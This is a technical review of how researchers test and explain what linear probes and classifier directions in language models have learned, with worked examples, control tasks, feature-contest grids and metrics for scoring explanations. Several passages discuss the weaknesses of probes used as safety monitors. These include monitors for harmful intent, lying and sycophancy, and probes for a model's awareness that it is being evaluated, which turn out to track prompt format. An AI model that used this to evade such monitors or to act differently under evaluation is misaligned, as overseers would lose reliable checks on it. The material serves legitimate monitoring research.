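# Explaining in words what a classifier or probe has learned: methods, findings and limits

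## What does a probe or classifier direction compute, and what would explain it?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal state of a larger neural network to find out whether that state carries information about some property of the input. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews how probes became a standard way of studying language models. Some researchers now also propose them as monitors that take little compute, for example to flag users who ask a chatbot for help with something harmful. A probe can do well on its test data for a reason nobody intended. If the harmful requests in the data also differ from the harmless ones in punctuation or layout, a probe that learned to detect layout will score about as well as one that learned to detect harm. Automated interpretability methods aim to expose such cases by describing in plain language what the probe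 responds to.

### From activation to score

A language model passes text through a stack of layers as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds, for each token, a vector of numbers, often several thousand of them. That vector is the activation. To build a probe, researchers run labelled texts through the network, save the activations from one layer and fit a linear classifier to them, while the network itself stays frozen. The classifier has one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant. Its score for an activation h is

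w · h + b

The dot product w · h multiplies each number in h by the matching weight and adds up the results. A score above zero puts the text in the positive class, and a score below zero puts it in the negative class. The usual way to find w and b is logistic regression, which turns scores into probabilities and adjusts the weights to bring those probabilities as close as possible to the labels. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) explains that the points where the score is exactly zero form a flat surface in the space of activations, and that w is perpendicular to this surface. w is called a "direction" because the score rises as an activation moves along w and stays the same as it moves parallel to the surface.

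Suppose a probe is meant to detect complaints among customer emails, and each activation has only three numbers. The first grows with angry wording, the second is 1 if the email ends in a full stop and 0 otherwise, and the third grows with the email's length. Suppose also that training produced w = (0.5, 2, 0) and b = −1.5.

| Email | h | w · h + b | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint with a full stop | (2, 1, 0.7) | 1 + 2 + 0 − 1.5 = 1.5 | complaint |
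| The same complaint without it | (2, 0, 0.7) | 1 + 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 | no complaint |
| Thank-you note with a full stop | (0, 1, 0.4) | 0 + 2 + 0 − 1.5 = 0.5 | complaint |
| The same note without it | (0, 0, 0.4) | 0 + 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 | no complaint |

If every complaint in the collected data ends in a full stop and no thank-you note does, the data contains only emails like those in the top and bottom rows, and the probe classifies them all correctly. The two middle rows show that it is detecting full stops rather than complaints.

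All of this arithmetic is visible, and anyone can print out the weights of a real probe too. But the numbers in a real activation aren't labelled with what they represent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) summarises the leading hypothesis, which is that a network stores more features than it has numbers to store them in, so the features overlap and each number takes part in many of them. A reader therefore can't tell from a list of four thousand weights whether full stops matter. To explain a direction is to name the features of the text that move the score, precisely enough that someone who has only the explanation could guess which new texts will score high.

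The same formula covers the last layer of an ordinary classifier. Each class has its own weight vector, and with two classes the prediction depends on the difference between the two vectors, which is again a single direction. A probe is trained on a frozen network's activations, whereas fine-tuning a classifier usually adjusts the network's weights along with the last layer, so the activations change to suit the label.

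### Noise, spurious correlation and true signal

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model. Their harmful examples came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They distinguish three things that a probe can pick up from such a training set:

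- Noise is a pattern peculiar to the training examples, which fails even on new examples from the same source.
- A spurious correlation predicts the label throughout the source, including the test set, and fails on data from elsewhere.
- True signal predicts the label in both places.

A probe can easily fit noise. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained image probes on 50 positive and 50 negative pictures for each of 148 concepts, and each activation contained far more numbers than there were pictures to fit. Logistic regression classified every training picture correctly for all 148 concepts. Under these conditions, a perfect training score is weak evidence that a probe has learned the concept. The standard remedy is to set some examples aside at random before training and test the probe on those, because a pattern that holds only for the training pictures will not help it classify new ones.

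A spurious correlation will survive a test on held-out data, because a random split puts it in both halves. If every complaint in the pool of emails ends in a full stop, so does every complaint in the test half, and a probe that detects full stops passes the test. Adding more emails from the same pool doesn't help.

A spurious feature predicts the label in the collected data but is not what the label means, so it stops working when the data change. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues define it as a feature that predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, teaching material from a university interpretability group, gives the example of a probe for texts that mention France. If most of those texts also mention Paris, the probe may have learned to detect Paris, and we can find out only by testing it on texts that contain one word and not the other.

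Smith and colleagues built a test set that differed systematically from the training data. It used other sources of prompts and new jailbreaks (text added to a request to get a model to comply), and it included harmful text inside innocent requests, such as an instruction to repeat the text in capitals. They compared an ordinary linear probe with one restricted to about twenty ready-made directions. Both were close to perfect on held-out examples from the original source, but the restricted probe did distinctly worse on the new data. The ordinary probe still reached an AUROC of 0.999 there, meaning that a random harmful request almost always scored above a random harmless one.

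Smith and colleagues obtained the 0.999 after repairing the training data. They had noticed that only the harmless class contained questions and that the two sources differed in formatting (some prompts ended in brackets, for example). They presume that a probe trained on the unrepaired data would have learned these differences and generalised less well.

### Three questions inside one

Someone who asks "what did my classifier learn?" may want to know any of three things.

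The dataset question is how the positive texts differ from the negative ones. It is only about the texts, so a patient reader could answer it without any network. Smith and colleagues note that the tools used to find these differences can be built on a different model from the one the probe will be trained on, because the interest is in "the properties of the data, not the model".

The direction question is which of those differences change w · h. The answer depends on the layer and token the activations came from, and on which of several equally good patterns training happened to find.

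The model question is which features the underlying network uses to produce its own behaviour. Training a probe doesn't change these features, because the network is frozen. In a fine-tuned classifier, the direction question and the model question are nearly the same, because the direction's score is the network's output, but for a probe they can have very different answers.

An experiment by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, gives a different answer to each. They worked with three open chat models and started from two groups of prompts, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it accepted. On the dataset question there are already two candidates, since the groups differ in how harmful the requests are and also in the reply that the model gives. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues looked at the odd cases, the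 harmful requests that the model accepted and the harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the activations of the odd cases mostly fell with the group that matched their harmfulness. A few tokens later, at the end of the fixed formatting that follows every request, they fell with the group that matched the model's reply. So the same prompts in the same network yield a harmfulness direction at one position and a refusal direction at the other. (Zhao and colleagues took the difference between group averages instead of training a probe, but the result is a direction all the same.)

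To answer the question about the model, they had to intervene on its activations. They took harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and appended a question about whether the request could cause harm. Without intervention, the model should answer no. It tended to answer yes when they added the harmfulness direction to the activations, but still answered no when they added the refusal direction. A "harmful request" probe trained at the later position could have detected refusal instead, even though its label looked right. Adding a direction to the activations is called steering. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept steering as evidence of causal influence, but warn that it can alter several features at once, so successful steering doesn't establish how the mechanism works.

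Activations can also contain information that does not affect the network's output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes on networks trained on artificial tasks recovered a property well above chance even when that property was random noise. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes recovered the count accurately from some final-layer activations, although swapping those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping activations did change the answer, even though probes could barely recover the count from them.

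### Explanations in words

In auto-interpretability, a language model writes the explanation and often scores it too. OpenAI researchers first automated this in 2023 for single neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, and others then applied the method to directions. The explaining model receives texts that strongly activate the neuron or direction and describes what those texts have in common.

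A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies directions that are easier to describe than single neurons. It is a network trained to rebuild each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary: h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction in the dictionary and nearly all strengths z are zero for any given input. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and the twenty ready-made directions in the harmful-intent experiment were latents. As Šekrst and Geld point out, the training rewards only accurate rebuilding. Researchers have to establish afterwards, usually by auto-interpretability, whether a latent means anything to a person.

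An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation or a direction as input, in place of text, and describes it in words without using a dictionary. Developers typically make one by further training a copy of the model whose activations it will describe. The output is fluent English, but Šekrst and Geld object that a sentence can correctly identify an activation and still be wrong about what that activation does.

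### Faithful and merely plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides terms for that objection. It calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome there, because the judge would trust a false account of that reasoning.

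Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings can't measure faithfulness. If people could judge whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is faithful. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the nicer-looking explanations go with correct answers, yet the highlighted words would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

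In the toy example above, the explanation "responds to complaints" is plausible and fits every email in the collected data, but deleting one full stop refutes it. For a probe, the training label already supplies this sort of explanation. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that, because of confirmation bias, researchers rarely question a direction they trained for a concept they had already named, though they scrutinise directions found by an unsupervised method.

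An explanation of a probe also has to say whether it aims to be faithful to the probe's direction or to the network. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) measured how far the two diverge in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Their motivating example is a harassment report that quotes an insult. The model may safely continue with the word "removed", while a probe may still register the insult. They traced which internal features fed a toxicity probe and which fed the next word, then deleted the features that fed only one of them. Deleting the features that fed only the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Deleting those that fed only the next word changed it every time and left the probe's score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where deleting the features that fed only the probe changed the next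 word in a quarter of cases.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap for a truth probe on the larger Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder twice, by how closely each one lined up with the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's own "True" or "False" answer was to it. Only 12 of the top 100 appeared on both lists, against fewer than one expected by chance. Removing latents that were on both lists flipped the model's answer in 13 to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for top-ranked latents from the probe's list alone and 1% for random ones. The shared latents would be expected to have more effect, since Tiwari and colleagues selected them partly for their effect on the answer, and the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when they ranked the latents on one half of the data and tested on the other. The results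 also cover only one probe at one layer of one model. The small overlap is more informative, because it means that a correct description of the latents closest to this probe's direction would mostly describe latents to which the model's answer is not especially sensitive.

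## Why does high accuracy not show which feature was learned?

When two features always occur together, accuracy can't show which one a probe learned. Researchers can find out, even without a written explanation, by training a probe on data that lacks the intended concept and measuring how well it does, or by testing it on examples where the two features predict opposite labels.

### Control tasks

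Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave an early warning about probe accuracy. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict each word's part of speech, choosing among 45 tags such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For comparison, they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and keeping that tag wherever the word appeared. Knowing grammar doesn't help with random tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

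A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two tasks selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with the hidden layer. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

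Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may therefore be mainly because a probe can identify words more easily from that layer, rather than because the layer represents grammar better.

Later work questioned the control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a task with one fixed tag per word lacks the ambiguity of real language and may be trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes ran on a randomly initialised model, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

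A bigger problem with control tasks is that they can't detect spurious features. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. But a probe that detects full stops in the complaint emails would also be highly selective, because full stops predict the real labels perfectly but don't predict random labels.

### A probe that never sees the concept

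Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also used their 148 image concepts, all of them kinds of object, to measure how far a probe can get on correlated features alone. The activations came from ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. With horses as the example, the procedure goes like this:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on further pictures without a horse, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
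3. Train a second probe with those 50 mistakes as its positive examples and the original 50 horseless pictures as its negative ones.
4. Test both probes on the same held-out pictures, 100 with a horse and 100 without.

The second probe's training data contains no horses. Even so, probes of this kind averaged 74% accuracy over the 148 objects, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that point the same way and close to 0 for two random directions in a space this large. Between an object's ordinary probe and the one trained without that object, it averaged 0.62. For comparison, the ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which tend to appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

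This shows that we can't conclude that a probe detects horses just because it is accurate, since 74% looks like a respectable result for a probe with so little training data. It doesn't prove that the ordinary probes get their 81% in the same way. The second probe learns from pictures that the first one scored highly, and the two share their negative examples, so the procedure itself produces some of the similarity between them. Some of the first probe's mistakes may also be near misses. If it mistakes a cow for a horse, the second probe may learn to detect legs and hide, which are not spurious in the same way as a green field.

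In a second, more direct test of the ordinary probes, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the background of each test picture with a random image that did not contain the object. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, barely above guessing. Pictures with pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which could lower the accuracy of any probe, but the accuracy of probes that had learned from outlines of the objects fell only from 63% to 59%. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from reliance on the background. Visualisations also suggested this reliance. The probe for cars responded to roads and vegetation, and the probe for buildings often relied on the upper corners of the picture, possibly to check for sky.

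Still, the ordinary probes had learned something about their concepts. Moving ResNet50's activations along the "dog" direction raised its predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time, where 50% would mean no connection. The direction seems to have mixed the concept with its usual surroundings, and the probe's accuracy doesn't show how much of each it contains.

### Which of two features wins

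In 2026, researchers tested which feature a classifier learns when two features predict the label equally well. Suppose someone wants a classifier to separate code from prose, but all the code in the collection contains Spanish text and all the prose is in English.

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | training, class X | test only |
| English | test only | training, class Y |

A classifier can fit the training data perfectly by detecting either the language or the code. In the two test-only cells, these features predict opposite labels, so the classifier's answers there show which one it uses. A fine-tuned language model tested this way used the language.

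The researchers repeated this with 37 features, ranging from capital letters to lying. They could build a proper grid for 663 pairs of features. They trained on each grid twice, once on each diagonal (for example, Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests. One language model wrote the passages, and a second checked that each passage had the intended features. In every contest, the researchers trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and also fine-tuned the whole model.

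They measured the outcome in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two classes. This is zero when the classifier is undecided and grows as it becomes more confident. D(A, B) is the average log-odds in favour of feature A over the two test-only cells, so a positive value means that A won. The researchers then looked for a single number s for each feature such that

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

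Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting the result. To check the fit, the researchers left out one pair at a time, computed the strengths from the rest and predicted the left-out pair's winner. They were right for 96.5% of pairs with probes and 92.4% with fine-tuning. The winner therefore depends mostly on a general property of each feature and only a little on the particular pairing.

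For probes, that property is close to how far the feature moves the average activation, and a short calculation shows why. Take each passage's activation, averaged over its tokens, and suppose that it equals a common baseline m, plus a vector a for Spanish or minus a for English, plus a vector b for code or minus b for prose. Spanish code then sits at m + a + b and English prose at m − a − b. A simple probe points from one class average to the other, which is the direction a + b. Spanish prose sits at m + a − b, so its score, measured from the midpoint m, is

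(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

The score is positive, and the probe follows the language, exactly when a is longer than b. For logistic regression this result is only approximate, but the measured strengths matched it well. The direction a + b contains both features, even though the longer one decides every conflict, so "detects Spanish" would be an incomplete description of this probe.

The rule holds less well for fine-tuning. For example, a random string planted once in a passage influenced the fine-tuned models much more than expected from its small effect on the average activation.

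The strongest features included the language of the passage and leetspeak (digits in place of letters), both of which change the whole text. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. This is a problem for using probes as safety monitors, because if the lies in a training set also happen to be more emotional than the true statements, a probe will probably learn the emotion. Making the weaker feature more blatant hardly helped. Rewriting passages so that, for example, every sentence was an outrageous lie shifted the probe's log-odds by about 0.22 on average, while the stronger feature typically won by 5 to 20. The rewriting changed the winner in only one of 663 probe contests. In fine-tuning, harmfulness became considerably more competitive on a model with 27 billion parameters, and the other safety features gained less.

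The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, though they put the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%. AI agents carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers worry most about the generation of the passages, which they only spot-checked. The ranking for probes was almost the same in four other models, so it is unlikely to be specific to Qwen3-1.7B, but a flaw in the passages would have affected those results too. The contests also used perfectly correlated features, and correlations in real datasets are often weaker.

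### Format mistaken for meaning

The same kind of grid has undermined the usual reading of probes for evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers have usually built these probes by comparing benchmark questions with messages from real users. The two groups differ in whether anyone is testing the model, but also in layout, because benchmark questions follow rigid templates. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated these differences for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Devbunova had another language model rewrite users' messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For the remaining cell, evaluation prompts in a casual format, she used opening lines from a dataset of test dialogues.

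The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation". The ordinary probe was trained only on the first and third groups. The paired probe was trained on examples from all four, so format no longer predicted the label in its training data.

| Prompts | Ordinary probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Lines from test dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
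| Users' messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe misclassified almost all of both new groups, as a format detector would. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two training groups. Tone can't explain it either, because when she had users' messages rewritten in formal academic language without the benchmark layout, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation.

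It is less clear what the paired probe learned. Both of its evaluation groups came from test datasets and both of its deployment groups came from the same collection of users' messages, so it could have learned to recognise the source by its typical subject matter. The probe classified every opening line of a dialogue as evaluation, though these lines give little sign that anyone is being tested. It also classified none of the prompts from the safety test sets HarmBench and AdvBench as evaluation, which is odd if it had learned a general notion of being tested. The experiment covers only one model, but it does show that a probe with near-perfect accuracy on its own training groups misclassified 94.5% of the reformatted messages.

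Paired training requires examples of all four combinations of the intended and unwanted features. The study that ran the contests between features tested whether three were enough. It added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the intended feature, and tested on the other. This worked in 69% of cases but failed when the unwanted feature was much stronger. Most failures involved safety behaviours such as lying.

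In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) draw a similar conclusion from weaker evidence. They trained probes on Qwen3-14B to tell apart deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation). The 250 questions for each kind of reasoning came from a different benchmark. At layer 32 of 40, the probes were 100% accurate. The team then subtracted the part of each activation that they could predict from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Probes trained on what was left were about 33.5% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

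This drop is only weak evidence that the probe relied on format rather than reasoning. Every question from one benchmark has the same reasoning label, so the source determines the label. Subtracting whatever the source predicts therefore leaves the three classes with nearly identical average activations, and a linear probe would fall to chance even if the original difference had been entirely about reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the step may remove genuine signal along with format. They leave for later work a milder version that would subtract only what the number of options and the length predict.

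They also tried steering the model from one kind of reasoning towards another, on at most 15 questions it had got wrong. The model then answered 40% correctly, compared with 31.7% when they steered it in random directions, a difference too small to interpret with so few questions. The experiment shows that 100% accuracy on such data is no evidence that the model represents the three kinds of reasoning separately, but it can't show that the probes were detecting format.

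Palit and colleagues traced which internal features contribute to their reasoning probe and found a more specific sign that it detects format. One feature appeared consistently on the reasoning prompts and was absent on the prompts that required memorised facts. It responded to constructions such as "formal or casual" and "fiction from nonfiction", which are typical of multiple-choice questions on any subject. Other features also contribute to the probe, so this one doesn't account for the whole score.

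### A different direction for each prompt

After dealing with format, a researcher still has to choose how to word the prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) tested how much the wording matters for evaluation awareness. Each probe direction is the average activation on prompts that announce a test minus the average on prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six wordings of each kind and paired them in all 36 combinations, keeping the task text the same so that only the framing could make the directions differ.

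Directions built from separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when the framing was fixed. The similarity fell to 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees, when the framings differed. These figures come from ten models in four families. Someone who repeated the experiment with new tasks but the same wording would find the direction extremely stable, and might take that as evidence that the direction captures the concept.

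The wording can also change the conclusion of a study. Researchers have used such directions to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested. They score each model by how well its direction separates test prompts from ordinary ones, at the layer where it does so best, and compare the scores with model size. Noël did this for four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. Depending on the framing, the correlation between score and size (on a logarithmic scale) ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 of the 36 framings and negative for 15. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether the relationship is positive or negative, and both results fall within this range.

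Four models are a very small sample for a correlation. However, each framing gave much the same trend on separate halves of the test items, and both the positive and negative correlations appeared again in two other model families. Noël also estimates that differences between the models account for only 0.8% of the variation in the scores. But that estimate comes from the same four Qwen models, and the corresponding estimates for the other two families were quite different.

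Noël then adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task. For each pair of prompts that went into a direction, he chose at random which one to subtract from the other, so that the result carried no consistent information about evaluation. He scored these directions the same way as the real ones. Their average scores were 70% to 116% of those that one of the earlier studies had published for four models. The scoring method partly explains this, since picking the best of many layers and ignoring the sign of the result raises the score of any direction.

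The two kinds of prompt in the test set are also easy to tell apart without any concept of evaluation. The test prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the ordinary prompts were real users' requests. A simple classifier given only the words in each prompt, without their order, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. It used words such as "choice" and "choices" as evidence of a test, and "write" and "message" as evidence of ordinary use. A direction that tracked only the vocabulary of multiple-choice questions could therefore score very well on this test set, though Noël makes no claim about whether models represent being evaluated.

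## How is an explanation written from examples, and how is it scored?

A grid of paired features can only test features that someone already suspects, so researchers can use auto-interpretability to find others. The method goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues' *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 write explanations of neurons and tested each explanation by using it to predict the neuron's activations.

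### From ranked texts to a sentence

Applied to a probe, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a corpus, meaning a large collection of texts. It can be the probe's own data or something broader, such as web pages.
2. Run every text through the network, take the activation from the layer and token that the probe uses, and compute w · h + b.
3. Rank the texts by score. Take some examples from the top, some from the middle quantiles (equal slices of the ranking) and some from texts to which the direction does not respond.
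4. Give the examples and their scores to a language model and ask for a short description of what raises the score.
5. Give a language model this description and some texts that played no part in step 4. Ask it to predict how the direction scores them, and compare its predictions with the real scores.

The texts in step 5 have to be new for the same reason a probe needs held-out data. If the examples in step 4 all happen to mention a weekday, an explanation about weekdays will fit them perfectly but fail on other texts.

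*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the procedure to the latents of sparse autoencoders and made it much cheaper. The researchers collected activations over 10 million tokens of web text and gave the explaining model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 examples of 32 tokens for each latent. Each example had the active tokens marked and their strengths listed after the text. Explaining a million latents this way would cost about $200. They expect such short excerpts to work badly for latents that respond to something spread over a longer passage. A probe for harmful intent, which scores a whole request, would probably need longer examples too.

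The choice of examples changes the explanation. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the top-activating examples often produced concise, specific explanations that described those examples accurately but missed the rest of the latent's activation range. Sampling at random from all active texts produced explanations that covered more of the range but sometimes described the top examples less well. Taking examples from each tenth of the range could make an explanation too broad to be informative. Smith and colleagues combined top examples with examples from each quantile, and added random inactive texts for the explaining model to contrast with the active ones.

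Researchers have to choose a cut-off for when a probe counts as active, such as the top 1% of scores. A latent doesn't need one because it is exactly zero on most texts. A probe gives every text a score, and training puts its zero point where it separates the two training classes, which may be a poor cut-off for web pages. The lowest-scoring texts are also worth explaining, because they show what counts towards the negative class. A probe trained on Smith and colleagues' unrepaired data, for example, might give questions low scores, and someone who read only its top texts could easily miss this.

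### The same direction on different corpora

Before anyone had automated the procedure, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much an explanation can depend on the corpus. They ran sentences from four datasets through BERT, an early language model from Google, and read the ten that activated each neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with the dates of events, and those from novels described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. Someone with only one of these datasets would have had a convincing explanation of the neuron that did not fit the others.

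Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a top ten or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top tens for neurons and in 14% of the random draws. Across the four datasets, they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. The top tens for randomly chosen directions contained patterns just as often (82%), even though nobody had trained those directions to detect anything. A clear pattern among the top texts is therefore weak evidence that a direction has one meaning.

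Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences that lie farthest along any direction tend to be near each other and to share a topic or a form. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so a linear classifier could tell the datasets apart with high accuracy. The farthest sentences in one dataset may therefore have nothing in common with the farthest in another.

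Some patterns did hold across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global concepts, which become more common as one moves along a direction from any starting point, from dataset-level concepts, which do so only in the region that one dataset occupies. They looked for words whose frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed this pattern, but only 7.4% did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

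A trained probe is more likely to have a meaning than a random direction, since it was trained to separate two classes. But the corpus matters at least as much. If we explained the complaint probe using only the original customer emails, a language model would probably just write "complaints". To reveal the role of full stops, the corpus has to include texts that have one feature without the other, such as thank-you notes with full stops. Web text contains many such texts, and Smith and colleagues mention that other researchers found a dataset flaw by ranking pretraining text with a probe.

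A broad corpus also has gaps. In one large sparse autoencoder that Paulo and colleagues examined, 15% of the latents never activated on 10 million tokens of web text, compared with 1% on text closer to its training data. Web text might likewise contain few examples relevant to a probe for a specialised subject, and the probe's top-scoring texts would then be only the closest matches available.

### Predicting the scores

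Bills and colleagues scored their explanations by simulation. A language model receives the explanation and a new text, and predicts how strongly the neuron activates on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. According to OpenAI's post on this work, the vast majority of the explanations for GPT-2's 307,200 neurons scored poorly. A little over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and then revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them.

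Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that need less compute. Detection and fuzzing are the most widely used of these.

| Score | What the scoring model does | Error that lowers the score | Error that it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on every token | Wrong tokens or wrong strengths | Errors on texts outside the test sample |
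| Detection | Decides which whole texts are active | Wrong kind of text | Wrong token in the right kind of text |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens are the active ones | Wrong tokens | Right token, wrong context |

Suppose a latent is active on the word "bank" only in texts about rivers. The explanation "the word 'bank'" would do well at fuzzing, where the scoring model only has to recognise the right token, but worse at detection, because it also fits texts about money. "Texts about rivers" would do well at detection but wouldn't help the scoring model find the marked token. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest using both scoring methods. Detection is the natural choice for the many probes that give one score to a whole text.

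If the scoring model reports its confidence in each answer, researchers can summarise detection or fuzzing by an AUROC, which measures how well the model tells active examples from inactive ones. Smith and colleagues used a test between detection and simulation, in which the scoring model estimated the highest activation in each text on a coarse scale. They then compared the order of these estimates with the order of the actual activations. Paulo and colleagues' fastest method replaced the scoring model with a small text-embedding model, which measures how similar each text is to the explanation.

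### Explanations that are too narrow or too broad

All these scores depend on which texts go into the test. Suppose a direction is active on 1,000 of the 100,000 texts in a corpus, and all 1,000 are numbered lists. The 200 with the highest activations are recipes, and the corpus contains no other recipes. A language model that receives only the top 40 texts will probably write "recipes". That explanation will get a perfect score if the test also takes its active texts from the top 200.

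The explanation does much worse over the whole corpus. Precision, the share of texts fitting the explanation that are active, is 200 out of 200, or 100%. Recall, the share of active texts that fit the explanation, is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. Balanced accuracy averages recall with the share of inactive texts that the explanation correctly rules out, which gives (20% + 100%) / 2 = 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanation misses that the direction responds to a text's layout.

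Now suppose that the language model writes "lists of any kind" and that the corpus also contains 1,000 bulleted lists, on which the direction is inactive. The table compares the two explanations. F1 combines precision P and recall R into a single score, 2PR / (P + R). The correlation is between whether an example fits the explanation and whether the direction is active on it.

| | "Recipes" | "Lists of any kind" |
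|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 50% |
| Recall | 20% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Accuracy is useless here, because an explanation that matched no texts would also be 99% accurate. Balanced accuracy penalizes the narrow explanation but is almost perfect for the broad one, even though half the texts the broad one matches are inactive, because the 1,000 bulleted lists are only about 1% of the 99,000 inactive texts. A typical test with 50 active texts and 50 random inactive ones has about a 60% chance of including no bulleted lists.

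Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned these two errors into sanity checks and applied them to 18 scores. They started with neurons, linear probes and other units for which they had a good concept and labels showing which inputs contained it. In one test, they removed half of the positive labels at random to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. In the other, they added one false positive label for every true one to imitate an explanation that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. The table shows how often a selection of the scores fell.

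| Score | Fell when labels were removed | Fell when labels were added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |

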